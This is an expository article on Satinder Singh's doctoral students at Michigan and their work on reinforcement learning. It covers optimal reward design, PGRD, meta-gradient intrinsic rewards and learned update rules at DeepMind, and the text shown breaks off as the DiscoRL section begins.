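# Satinder Singh's doctoral students and their influence on reinforcement learning

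## Singh's students at Michigan and where they went

Satinder Singh, whose university also lists him as Satinder Singh Baveja, is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. He took his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993 with a dissertation called *Learning to Solve Markovian Decision Processes*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Satinder Singh*, a page in a public database of who supervised whom, lists his adviser as Andrew Barto, who won a Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. DeepAI's *Satinder Singh*, a short profile, lists a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT, posts at Harlequin, the University of Colorado, AT&T Labs and a venture capital company, and then a professorship at the University of Michigan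 from 2002. Singh later joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. It is unclear what post he holds in late 2026. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Satinder Singh 0001* gives both DeepMind and Michigan as affiliations, without dates, and in September 2025 the University of Michigan's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing* (2025) still described him as a professor there who leads a reinforcement learning group.

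Singh and his students at Michigan worked on two questions about reward. One was what reward a designer should give an agent, and whether the agent could learn that reward itself. The other was what an agent should do when it is uncertain which reward its user intends. Many of the resulting papers had a doctoral student as first author.

### Reward, return, policy and policy gradient

A driver commutes to the same office every morning. At each junction, the driver sees where the car is (the *state*) and picks a turning (the *action*). The *reward* is minus one for every minute on the road. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trip, so a 20-minute trip has a return of −20. The *policy* is the driver's rule for choosing a turning in each situation. It can involve chance, such as taking the ring road on half of all mornings and the road through town on the others. When a task has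 no natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, with γ a little below 1. This keeps the sum finite and makes near rewards count for more than distant ones.

The Markov decision process in the title of Singh's dissertation is the mathematical form of such a problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state is enough to predict what comes next, so it doesn't matter how the driver reached the junction.

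A *policy gradient* method adjusts the numbers inside a policy in the direction that raises the expected return. Suppose a single number θ sets the probability *p* of taking the ring road, through the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and suppose the ring road takes 20 minutes and the road through town 30. The expected return is then −20*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 30, which rises with *p*. Anyone who knew both times would simply take the ring road. The learner doesn't know them, and has only the trips it has made. It can still estimate the slope of the expected return from those trips, because of an identity on which the whole family of methods rests:

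slope of expected return = average of (return × slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

At *p* = 1/2, the slope of the log-probability is +1/2 for the ring road and −1/2 for the road through town. A morning on the ring road therefore contributes −20 × 1/2 = −10, and a morning in town contributes −30 × −1/2 = +15. The two are equally frequent, so the average is +2.5, and the learner raises θ a little. Over many mornings it comes to choose the ring road more often, without comparing the two routes directly. Deep reinforcement learning works the same way, but replaces θ with the thousands or millions of parameters of a neural network.

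In this example, the same reward measures how well the commute went and drives the learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, pointed out that a designer can use a different reward for each purpose. A designer who wants a chess program to win may do better to reward it for capturing the opposing queen as well, since wins and losses come too rarely to teach it much. The designer judges the agent by the *task reward* and builds it to pursue the *intrinsic reward*.

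### Six careers

Six researchers matter most for what follows. The dates and posts in the table come from dissertations, personal pages and bibliographies where these exist. For some co-advisers, the only evidence is joint papers, and the table marks those cases.

| Name | Doctorate | Dissertation | Co-adviser | First post | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Sorg | 2011 | *The Optimal Reward Problem: Designing Effective Reward for Bounded Agents* | Richard Lewis | Facebook, by 2012 | Facebook (2012) |
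| Xiaoxiao Guo | — | — | Lewis and Honglak Lee (joint papers) | — | — |
| Junhyuk Oh | 2018 | *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Planning, Generalization, and Improved Exploration* | Lee (joint papers) | DeepMind, by 2019 | Head of reinforcement learning, Ineffable Intelligence (September 2026) |
| Zeyu Zheng | 2022 | *Advances in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (subtitle omitted) | None named | — | Research scientist, Google DeepMind, Seattle (undated) |
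| Vivek Veeriah | — | — | Lewis (joint papers) | — | — |
| Shun Zhang | 2020 | — | Edmund Durfee (joint papers) | — | — |

The rows for Guo and Veeriah have few details because their link to Singh is based on papers. Singh's publication list, the University of Michigan's *Papers in Reverse Chronological Order*, shows Guo as first author of four papers between 2013 and 2017 and Veeriah as first author of three, the latest from 2021. It includes titles and venues but no degrees or jobs. For Shun Zhang, the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only the year and the university.

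Sorg's case is the best documented of the early ones. Singh and Lewis co-chaired the dissertation committee, and Sorg thanked "Satinder and Rick" as joint advisers. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012), presented at a conference in June of the year after the dissertation, returned to the same subject and listed Sorg as a co-author affiliated with Facebook. Sorg, the student who had done most to work out the optimal reward problem (the search for the intrinsic reward that makes a given agent earn the most task reward), was therefore in industry within about a year of finishing. Guo's first paper with Singh and Lewis, on carrying rewards over from one task to the next, appeared in 2013.

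In a 2017 interview with the conference organiser RE•WORK, Oh recalled that he was interested in deep generative models, networks that produce new images or other data, before he turned to reinforcement learning at Michigan. He began his doctorate working with both Lee and Singh, and his first project, predicting future frames of Atari video games, led him to ask how and why people learn to act. The dblp bibliography dates his dissertation to 2018, and in 2019 he was one of many co-authors of the *Nature* paper about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

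Oh stayed at DeepMind for years, and in 2025 he was first author of another *Nature* paper, on a system that discovers reinforcement learning algorithms automatically. His co-authors included Singh, seven years after Oh's doctorate, and David Silver, who left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported on September 7 that Oh had joined the company to run reinforcement learning, and that three other former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's had joined in the same group. The company had raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, which makes Oh's job the most prominent that any of the six students is known to hold.

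Zheng defended on June 16, 2022. The University of Michigan's *Zeyu Zheng Dissertation Defense* (2022) lists Singh as chair and no co-chair. The dissertation addresses four problems. The first, which Sorg had also studied, is how to find reward functions that help an agent learn, and Zheng approaches it with deep networks and policy gradients. The others are credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward), learning useful descriptions of the state, and learning models accurate enough to plan with. Zheng's personal page, whose newest entries date from 2023, lists Google DeepMind in Seattle as employer and Singh as doctoral supervisor.

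Zheng and Oh overlapped in Singh's group, and in 2018 they published *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* with Singh as their only co-author. The 2020 follow-up had eight authors, including Silver. The author lists on Veeriah's papers grew in a similar way. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is by Veeriah, Oh and Singh, while Veeriah's first-author papers from 2019 and 2021 each have nine authors, again including Silver. It is therefore harder to credit Michigan for the later work than for the work up to 2018.

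### Other students, and the case of Kareem Amin

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists six students of Singh's: Michael James (2005), Matthew Rudary (2009), Robert Cohn (2016), Nan Jiang (2017), and Qi Zhang and Shun Zhang (both 2020). The list is incomplete. It omits Sorg, Oh and Zheng, although Singh co-chaired one of their committees and chaired another. The site relies partly on readers to send in names. Sorg's acknowledgments also suggest gaps, since only two of the seven lab-mates thanked there, Rudary and Cohn, are in the database. The other five include Erik Talvitie, Britton Wolfe and Jeshua Bratman, but some of the five may have had a different adviser or taken a different degree, so they can't simply be added to the count.

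Jiang worked on the theory of planning and learning from limited data. With Singh and Lewis, he studied how far ahead an agent should plan when its model of the world is inaccurate, in a paper that won a best paper award at a 2015 conference on multi-agent systems. Cohn studied which questions an agent should ask the person it works for. Qi Zhang studied commitments, which are one agent's promises to another about what it will bring about, and what they can mean when the agent making them may still learn something that changes its plans. James, from the earliest cohort, wrote with Wolfe and Singh on predictive state representations, which describe the state of a system through predictions of what an observer would see next.

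Kareem Amin often appears alongside these students because of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper with Jiang and Singh on inferring what a person wants from their behavior over a series of tasks. The documents show that Amin collaborated with Singh, but not that Amin was a doctoral student of Singh's. The University of Michigan publication list includes Amin as a co-author of that paper and of a 2016 paper with Singh and Michael Wellman about security games, but gives no position or degree. Amin's absence from the genealogy database proves little, given who else is absent. It also remains unclear whether Amin was a postdoctoral researcher at Michigan and which university awarded the doctorate.

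Similarly, Risto Vuorio's profile at WhiRL, a research group at Oxford, mentions earlier work with Singh at Michigan but lists only one degree, a master's from Aalto University in Finland. The work with Singh was on meta-gradients, which are gradients taken through an agent's own learning step.

### What the co-advisers brought

Singh shared much of the advising with three Michigan colleagues from different fields, and the way they divided it matches the two questions about reward fairly closely.

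Richard Lewis, in the psychology department, worked with Singh and Andrew Howes to develop an approach called computational rationality, which explains people's behavior as the best they can do given the limits of their minds. One of their studies applied it to eye movements during reading tasks, where a person must trade speed against accuracy. The bounded agent in Sorg's title, an agent with limited computation, memory or knowledge, is the same idea applied to machines. Lewis and Singh both co-wrote all six of Sorg's papers on reward from 2010 to 2012, so it is unclear from the author lists which of them had the idea first.

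Honglak Lee brought deep learning to the work of Singh's students. According to his University of Michigan page, he earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2010 under Andrew Ng, focuses on deep learning and representation learning (how a network finds useful features in raw data), and is also chief scientist of LG AI Research. Lee first appears in Singh's list in 2014, on a paper by Guo about playing Atari games in real time, and then on most of what Oh wrote as a student.

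Sorg, Singh and Lewis had devised a method for learning a reward by gradient ascent, but its users had to write the reward's features by hand and could only combine them linearly. In 2016, *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Guo, Singh and colleagues including Lewis and Lee, removed that restriction with deep learning and used the learned reward as a bonus to improve a planning program on Atari games. The paper combined the reward problem from Sorg's period with the networks from Lee's field, and Zheng and Oh took up this combination two years later.

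Edmund Durfee works on multi-agent planning, which studies how agents coordinate their actions with each other or with people. His influence is mostly on the second question. Singh's list has eleven papers from 2011 to 2021 with Cohn, Shun Zhang or Qi Zhang as first author. Durfee co-wrote all of them, Lewis only one and Lee none. Someone who studies how agents query, make commitments to and wait for one another has an obvious reason to care about an agent with incomplete information about what its user wants, and Cohn and Shun Zhang both wrote about choosing what to ask. Singh therefore supervised the two lines of work with largely separate students. Jiang is a partial exception, having written papers on planning with Lewis and the paper on inferring people's wishes with Amin.

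## How an agent can be given, or can learn, a better reward

### The optimal reward problem

A designer has an environment *M*, an agent *A*, and a set 𝓡 of reward functions that could go into the agent. Built with a candidate reward *R*, the agent acts in *M* and produces a history *h*, the full sequence of its observations and actions. The designer scores that history by the task reward. The optimal reward problem is to find

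R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximizes E[U(h)], where *A* produces h by pursuing R in *M*

and U(h) is the task return. The candidate reward affects which history comes about, but plays no part in the score. Bratman and colleagues credit this formulation to a 2010 article by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg.

If 𝓡 includes the task reward, the best reward in 𝓡 does at least as well as the task reward. An unbounded agent that pursues the task reward already earns as much of it as possible, so no other reward can improve the result. A bounded agent falls short of that maximum, so a different reward could lead it to earn more task reward.

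Suppose an agent is in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. It can step left or right, though a left step from cell 0 leaves it in place. Before every step, it compares the total undiscounted reward of all two-step plans. From cell 0, no two-step plan gets past cell 2, so every plan has a total reward of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

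With an added bonus of 0.1 times the cell number each time the agent enters a cell, two steps right from cell 0 are worth 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while a plan that starts with a left step is worth at most 0.1. The agent therefore goes right, and the same comparison keeps it going right. In cell 3, finishing is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while stepping back and returning is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it finishes.

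This only works if the bonus suits the planner. Suppose the designer removes the task reward of 1 from the agent's reward and leaves only the bonus. In cell 3, finishing is now worth 0.4, while stepping back to cell 2 and returning is worth 0.5, so the agent moves between the two cells forever instead of finishing. The same bonus that helps a two-step planner also traps a planner that looks three steps ahead, even with the task reward in place. From cell 3, the three-step planner can step back, return and then finish, for 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.9, which beats the 1.4 for finishing immediately. But each time it returns to cell 3, it plans again and steps back again.

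### Five experiments with bounded agents

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured that in many environments a bounded agent with the best intrinsic reward outperforms the best bounded agent that pursues the task reward. The comparison assumes that all of each agent's other settings, such as its learning rate and planning depth, are also the best possible. Finding the best settings is intractable, so the experiments held the settings fixed and changed only the reward. Better settings might therefore have produced part of the gain without a change in reward.

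In the first experiment a bird forages for worms in a 3×3 grid of dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The task reward is 1 per worm, and from the worst position the planner must look eight steps ahead to find one. The intrinsic reward combined a reward for eating with a recency bonus of 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that cell. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights for these two terms at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moves randomly whatever its reward, and from depth 8 the task reward is optimal, so the intrinsic reward did not help at those depths. At the depths in between it helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

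Three variants left the planning depth unlimited but limited the agent in another way. In one, the bird can't see the worm until it stands on it. In another, the bird's location sensor can't tell apart two cells in a dark room. In the third, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, an effect its model can't represent. The table gives worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

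| Variant | Random movement | Task reward | Best intrinsic reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm variant, the reference agent remembers which corridors it has checked. In the other two variants, it is the best agent that avoids the troublesome cells. With the task reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted some chance of coming out on the other. The best intrinsic reward penalized places where the model had been predicting badly, and the bird took the longer route. The weights found for the dark room also worked well in the fan variant, at 0.0782 worms per step.

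The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line. The agent learned action values without a model. A reward close to the height of the tip minus 0.1 helped at every resolution of the agent's value function except the coarsest. Sorg and colleagues constructed the other four tasks themselves, and they picked the reward features to suit each limitation. The experiments are good evidence that helpful rewards exist, but weaker evidence that a designer could find one for an unfamiliar problem.

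### PGRD, or differentiating through the planner

The 2010 experiments found their rewards by simulating one candidate after another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this search with an algorithm that improves the reward while the agent is running. They called it PGRD, for "policy gradient for reward design". It rests on the observation that a planner turns a reward into behavior by a fixed procedure. The reward's parameters are therefore also parameters of the policy, and a policy gradient method can adjust them. At every time step the agent does the following:

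1. It plans to depth *d* with the current reward, which gives each action *a* a score Q(*a*).
2. It picks an action with probability proportional to e^(τQ(*a*)), where τ sets how strongly it favors the top score.
3. It computes how the log-probability of that action changes with each reward parameter, and adds the result to a decaying record *z* of earlier such slopes.
4. It receives the task reward *r* and moves the reward parameters by a small step in the direction *r* × *z*.

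The third step requires a derivative of the planner. The slope of the log-probability is τ times the difference between the slope of the chosen action's score and the average slope over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The slope of a score follows almost the same recursion as the score itself:

∇Q_*d*(*o*, *a*) = ∇R(*o*, *a*) + γ Σ T(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) ∇Q_(*d*−1)(*o*′, *b*)

Here *o* is the current observation, T is the model's probability of each next observation *o*′, and *b* is the best action after *o*′. The agent can compute scores and slopes in the same pass.

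In the corridor, let θ be the weight on the cell number, which was 0.1 above. From cell 0, the best plan that starts with a right step enters cells 1 and 2, so it scores 3θ, with a slope of 3. The best plan that starts with a left step scores θ, with a slope of 1. With θ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.55, and the average slope is 2.1. A right step adds 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 to the record, and a left step adds 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. If the agent goes right and the reward of 1 arrives before that 0.9 has faded, the right step raises θ.

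Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges, typically to a local optimum, when the model is fixed and some technical conditions hold. They also proved that a reward with a separate entry for every pair of observation and action can make up for any error in the planner's model. To test this, they gave the foraging bird a model that left out the walls between the corridors. At every planning depth shown, the bird still reached optimal behavior, but it took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The depth-0 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest.

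### Rewards compared with leaf evaluation

Chess programs have long compensated for short planning horizons with a leaf evaluation, which estimates how good the position is at the depth where the search stops. Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* whether changing the reward achieves anything that leaf evaluation can't.

Let L(*s*) be the leaf evaluation of state *s*. Adding γL(*s*′) − L(*s*) to the reward for every step from *s* to *s*′ has the same effect as the leaf evaluation. Over a plan of *H* steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving a total addition of γ^*H* L(*s_H*) − L(*s*₀). The last term is the same for every plan, so the planner ranks plans exactly as it would with the leaf evaluation. With L equal to 0.1 times the cell number, the corridor agent gets +0.1 for a step right and −0.1 for a step left. Going back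 and forth then adds nothing, so the agent stops doing it.

The reverse doesn't hold, because when two plans reach the same state by different routes, a leaf evaluation adds the same amount to both, while a general reward can favor one route. Sorg and colleagues found that this extra freedom doesn't help a planner that computes its tree exactly but stops early, because the true value of each leaf corrects the whole error. Planners that sample also make errors inside the tree, which a leaf evaluation can't correct.

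They tested this on random 5×5 mazes with eight pits, using UCT, a tree search that simulates many trajectories and concentrates on the promising ones. With 100 trajectories per decision, agents with learned rewards came close to optimal behavior at every depth tested, up to 15. Learned leaf evaluations did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. The mazes were small enough to store a separate reward for every transition in a table, which would be impossible in most real problems.

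Learning a reward also takes computing time that the agent could have spent planning. Bratman and colleagues compared the two uses at equal CPU time per decision. In a small foraging task, learning the reward worked better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, planning more deeply with the task reward worked better. In Othello, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search settings. But given the same time, an agent that learned its reward and searched less still played better than one that searched more without learning.

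### PGRD on Atari games

To apply PGRD to Atari games, Guo and colleagues replaced hand-written reward features with a convolutional network. The network takes the last four screens as input and outputs a bonus for each action, which UCT adds to the change in game score. The original PGRD gradient was so noisy that it could make the network diverge, so they subtracted a running average of the task reward to reduce the noise. Training lasted up to 5,000 games or a million steps and changed only the bonus. UCT used the game emulator as a perfect model throughout.

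The learned bonus significantly improved UCT on 18 of 25 games. It also raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues ran two further baselines that spent at least as much extra time on search, one with twice the depth and one with twice as many trajectories. The learned bonus beat the better of these two on 15 of the 18 games. The table shows mean scores over 20 games.

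| Game | UCT | UCT with more search (better of two) | UCT with learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 826,785 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 6,259 | 10,312 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,824 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 144,410 | 103,351 |

In Q\*bert, a player who falls off the pyramid loses a life only many steps later, too far ahead for a limited search to find reliably. The network learned to give a negative bonus to the step over the edge. In Asterix and Space Invaders, more search helped more than the learned bonus did, and in Up'n Down the average score fell with the bonus.

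### Rewards for agents that learn

PGRD leaves the planner fixed and learns only the reward. Most deep reinforcement learning agents have no planner. Their policy is a network that changes with every update, and the reward affects behavior only through those updates. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) therefore differentiated through the update rather than through a planner.

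Let θ now stand for the policy's parameters and η for those of the intrinsic reward r_η. The agent first makes an ordinary policy gradient update on the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_(task + λ·intrinsic)(θ)

The designer cares about J_task(θ′), the task return of the updated policy. It depends on η only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

∇_η J_task(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

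The first factor is a normal policy gradient for the task reward, taken at the new policy. For the second, differentiate the update. The old parameters θ and the task reward don't contain η, so they drop out. For an action *a_t* taken in state *s_t*, what remains is

∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ γ^(*i*−*t*) ∇_η r_η(*s_i*, *a_i*)] ∇_θ log π_θ(*a_t* | *s_t*)

where π_θ is the policy and the sum runs over the steps *i* from *t* to the end of the episode. The algorithm multiplies the two factors to get the meta-gradient and moves η a small step along it. Strictly, the first factor calls for a fresh episode under the new policy. Zheng and colleagues reused the old one and corrected for the mismatch by weighting each action by how much likelier the new policy makes it.

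When the commuter is equally likely to take the 20-minute ring road or the 30-minute road through town, the task reward alone moves θ by 2.5α on average. If taking the ring road also earns an intrinsic reward of η, the update grows by αλη/2 on the half of mornings when the commuter takes it. The average update becomes α(2.5 + λη/4), so θ′ grows by αλ/4 for each unit of η. For a small step, the task return rises with θ′ at a slope of about 2.5. The product of these two rates is 0.625αλ, which is positive, so the algorithm raises the intrinsic reward for the ring road. For an intrinsic reward on the road through town, the product would be negative, and the algorithm would lower that reward.

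PGRD has the same two-level structure as the 2018 method, but uses a planner in place of the learning step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still groups the two methods in one family.

Zheng and colleagues added their method to A2C, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. It beat plain A2C on all 15, by more than ten percent on nine. They also compared it with a much simpler method, a small constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive, which did better than theirs on Space Invaders and Asterix. The comparison with plain A2C somewhat favors the new method, because they reported its best result for each game from a search over its settings, while A2C ran with its defaults.

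The second set of tests used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, without tuning for each robot. To make learning harder, the environment gave the task reward only every 20 steps. The learned intrinsic reward clearly improved PPO, another standard policy gradient algorithm, on four robots and made it worse on the fifth, the four-legged Ant. In a further run, the policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone. Compared with training on both rewards, it did about as well on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The intrinsic reward evidently contained much of the information needed for the task, since a constant bonus for staying alive could never teach a robot to walk forward.

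### Limits of the 2018 method and later answers

The chain rule above tracks the intrinsic reward's effect through a single update. A reward for exploring may lower task reward now and raise it a thousand updates later, but the one-step gradient doesn't count that later gain. Zheng, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2020 by training intrinsic rewards over whole lifetimes. Another remedy is to differentiate through several updates at once. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) does this for extra prediction tasks instead of rewards, with the agent making *K* updates before the outer level makes one. The one-step version is still in use. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a coefficient in the policy update and scores the updated policy on separate data, whereas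 Zheng and colleagues reused the same episode.

The method also stalls when the task reward is very rare. If an episode earns no task reward, the first factor of the meta-gradient is zero and the intrinsic reward doesn't change. Devidze made this criticism in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), in a chapter based on a 2022 conference paper, and added a bonus for rarely visited states to the learned reward. By Devidze's theorem, a simplified learner in a chain with the goal 20 steps to one side and 40 cells on the other is expected to need at least 524,288 time steps to learn without the bonus, 1,240 with the bonus alone, and at most 62 with both the bonus and the learned reward.

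Devidze also removed the restriction to policy gradient learners. The new rule raises the intrinsic reward of actions that earn more task reward than the policy's average in that state. It needs only recorded trajectories, so it also works with Q-learning. The combined method beat the methods it was compared with in small navigation tasks. One of these was a reimplementation of the 2018 method without meta-gradients, so the results don't show whether the combined method beats the original.

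In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treated the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the rewards given to the first, and trained it on how well the first agent ended up doing. Because this method doesn't differentiate the learner, it avoids the heavy computation of second-order gradients and works with any learner, though the training signal may be noisier. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, agents that trained for 4,000 steps on the learned rewards succeeded more often than agents with hand-designed rewards.

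That comparison excludes the earlier training phase, which required many related tasks and hand-designed rewards for them. The learned rewards carried over to new goal positions but did much worse on kinds of tasks not included in training. Pappalardo and colleagues left a direct comparison with meta-gradients to future work.

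## From learned rewards to learned learning rules at DeepMind

Zheng, Oh and Singh's 2018 method used a meta-gradient to learn η, the parameters of an intrinsic reward. The same chain rule works for anything that shapes an agent's learning, as long as the agent's update is differentiable. For example, η could instead be a discount factor or the weights of a network that replaces the entire update formula, and an outer algorithm would still adjust it to raise the task return. Singh, several of his students and their colleagues at DeepMind explored these possibilities between 2018 and 2025.

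The idea also came from Xu, van Hasselt and Silver at DeepMind. Their paper *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used it to adjust two settings while the agent was learning, the discount γ and λ, which sets how far the agent relies on rewards it has received rather than on its own estimates of future reward. On the usual scale for Atari scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, the median over 57 games rose from 211.9% with a hand-tuned discount to 292.9% when games started from positions in human play. From the standard starting positions, it rose from 257.1% to 287.6%. The paper describes the work of Zheng, Oh and Singh as contemporaneous, and later papers by Singh's students cite both.

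### Rewards that pay off over a lifetime

The 2018 reward method accounted for only one update ahead, so it undervalued exploration. Suppose the commuter has never tried a certain back road. Its travel time is fixed, but is equally likely to be 15 or 35 minutes. The ring road takes 20. The first trip on the back road therefore takes five minutes longer on average, so a method that scores each trip separately discourages it. But over 200 mornings, trying the back road once and then sticking with the faster route gives an average return of −3,507.5, compared with −4,000 for never leaving the ring road.

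In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues therefore scored intrinsic rewards by the task reward an agent earns over its whole lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a new task. The agent learns by policy gradient from the intrinsic reward alone, and only the reward function carries over to the next lifetime. This function is a recurrent network that takes the agent's entire history as input, so it can reward the agent's first visit to a room but not its tenth.

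A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues cut the chain after *N* updates and trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function *V*, to estimate the task reward still to come in the rest of the lifetime. The score for an action at step *t* is then

G = r_(*t*+1) + γ r_(*t*+2) + … + γ^(*n*−1) r_(*t*+*n*) + γ^*n* V(history up to step *t*+*n*)

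For the commuter, *V* would be about −15 × 199 = −2,985 after a fast first trip on the back road and −20 × 199 = −3,980 after a slow one. The score therefore immediately includes the benefit of having tried the road. The gradient still accounts for the reward's effect on the policy's parameters through only *N* updates.

The experiments used small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward favored unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favored going straight back to it. A standard bonus for rarely visited states kept the agent exploring after it had found the goal. In a second world, objects A and C had uncertain values and B was never worth collecting. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in turn, avoid B, and then return to whichever was better. When the values of A and C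 swapped every 250 episodes, the reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the policy more random and quicker to adapt.

These comparisons are somewhat uneven, because the learned reward was trained over many earlier lifetimes and the baselines started from scratch. The transfer tests are more informative. Rewards learned with actor-critic agents (policy gradient agents that also estimate future reward) also helped agents that used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. The rewards still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions or added diagonal moves, because a reward specifies what to reach and the new agent can learn how to get there. RL², a method that transfers a trained policy, did better than the learned reward on the original tasks but poorly with the reversed actions.

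Zheng did this work as an intern at DeepMind. The paper cites both the 2018 reward method and Xu's paper as sources of its meta-gradient.

### Veeriah's questions and subgoals

Veeriah used the meta-gradient to choose what an agent should predict. An agent often learns better features if it also practices side predictions, or auxiliary tasks, as a commuter might predict the number of red lights in the next ten minutes. Researchers had usually chosen these prediction questions by hand. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019), Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues trained a network to choose them, judging each set by how well the agent did on its main task after several updates. In the strictest test, the agent's features came only from learning to answer the discovered questions. On Atari games, it eventually scored about as well as a standard agent, IMPALA, did after 200 million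 frames, though it took longer. With hand-made questions it learned almost nothing. When the agent learned from the main task as well, the discovered questions brought large gains on six of the ten games that best suited auxiliary tasks, small gains on two and losses on two.

The second extension was to options, which are reusable skills that last several steps, such as walking to a doorway. In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) gave each option its own intrinsic reward and stopping rule, and learned both by meta-gradient across many tasks. A manager network, the only network given the current task, chose between options and single actions. After training, Veeriah and colleagues froze the options and gave them to an untrained manager in larger 3D mazes. This manager learned faster than an agent without options on all four sets of mazes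 and ended with higher scores on three. The options lasted about 12 steps each and accounted for more than 95% of the agent's behavior.

### A whole update rule from toy environments

In all of this work a human-designed formula still turned experience into updates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* replaced most of that formula with a network. In it, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had each agent output a policy and a vector *y* of 30 numbers for every state. Nobody specified what *y* should mean. The update rule is a recurrent network that runs backward over a stretch of experience. Its inputs are the rewards, the ends of episodes, the discount, the probability of each chosen action, and *y* at the current and next states. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ for every step, and the agent changes its parameters in the direction

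average of (π̂ × slope of the log-probability of the action taken − α × slope of the distance between *y* and ŷ)

where α weights the second part. If π̂ were simply the return, the first part would be the ordinary policy gradient. The second part has no use at first, since *y* has no meaning. It becomes useful only if the rule comes to put helpful information in *y* and to use it when setting π̂. The rule never takes the observations or the actions themselves as input, so it can train agents in entirely different environments.

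Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 15 toy environments, mostly grid worlds and short chains with delayed rewards. It beat A2C, the policy gradient algorithm from the 2018 experiments, on most of them. The vector *y* contained almost all the information in a conventional value function, the estimate of future reward central to most reinforcement learning. The learned rule also used bootstrapping, correcting a prediction with a later prediction instead of waiting for the final result. A variant that kept an ordinary value function and learned only π̂ did much worse.

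The same rule then trained new agents on Atari games, and they beat human scores on 14 of them. They still did worse than A2C overall, and Oh and colleagues had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand for the new games. Training the rule was also very unstable without several penalty terms. But the number of Atari games with superhuman scores grew as they trained the rule on more toy environments, which suggested that a larger and harder set of environments would produce a better rule.

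The two lines of work from 2018 had also merged by then. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver wrote *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) with Oh, Singh and Matteo Hessel. Their method used a recurrent network to produce the agent's learning target while the agent worked on a single task.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published DiscoRL, a larger version of the 2020 experiment, in *Nature*. The scores and technical details below come from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of their paper.

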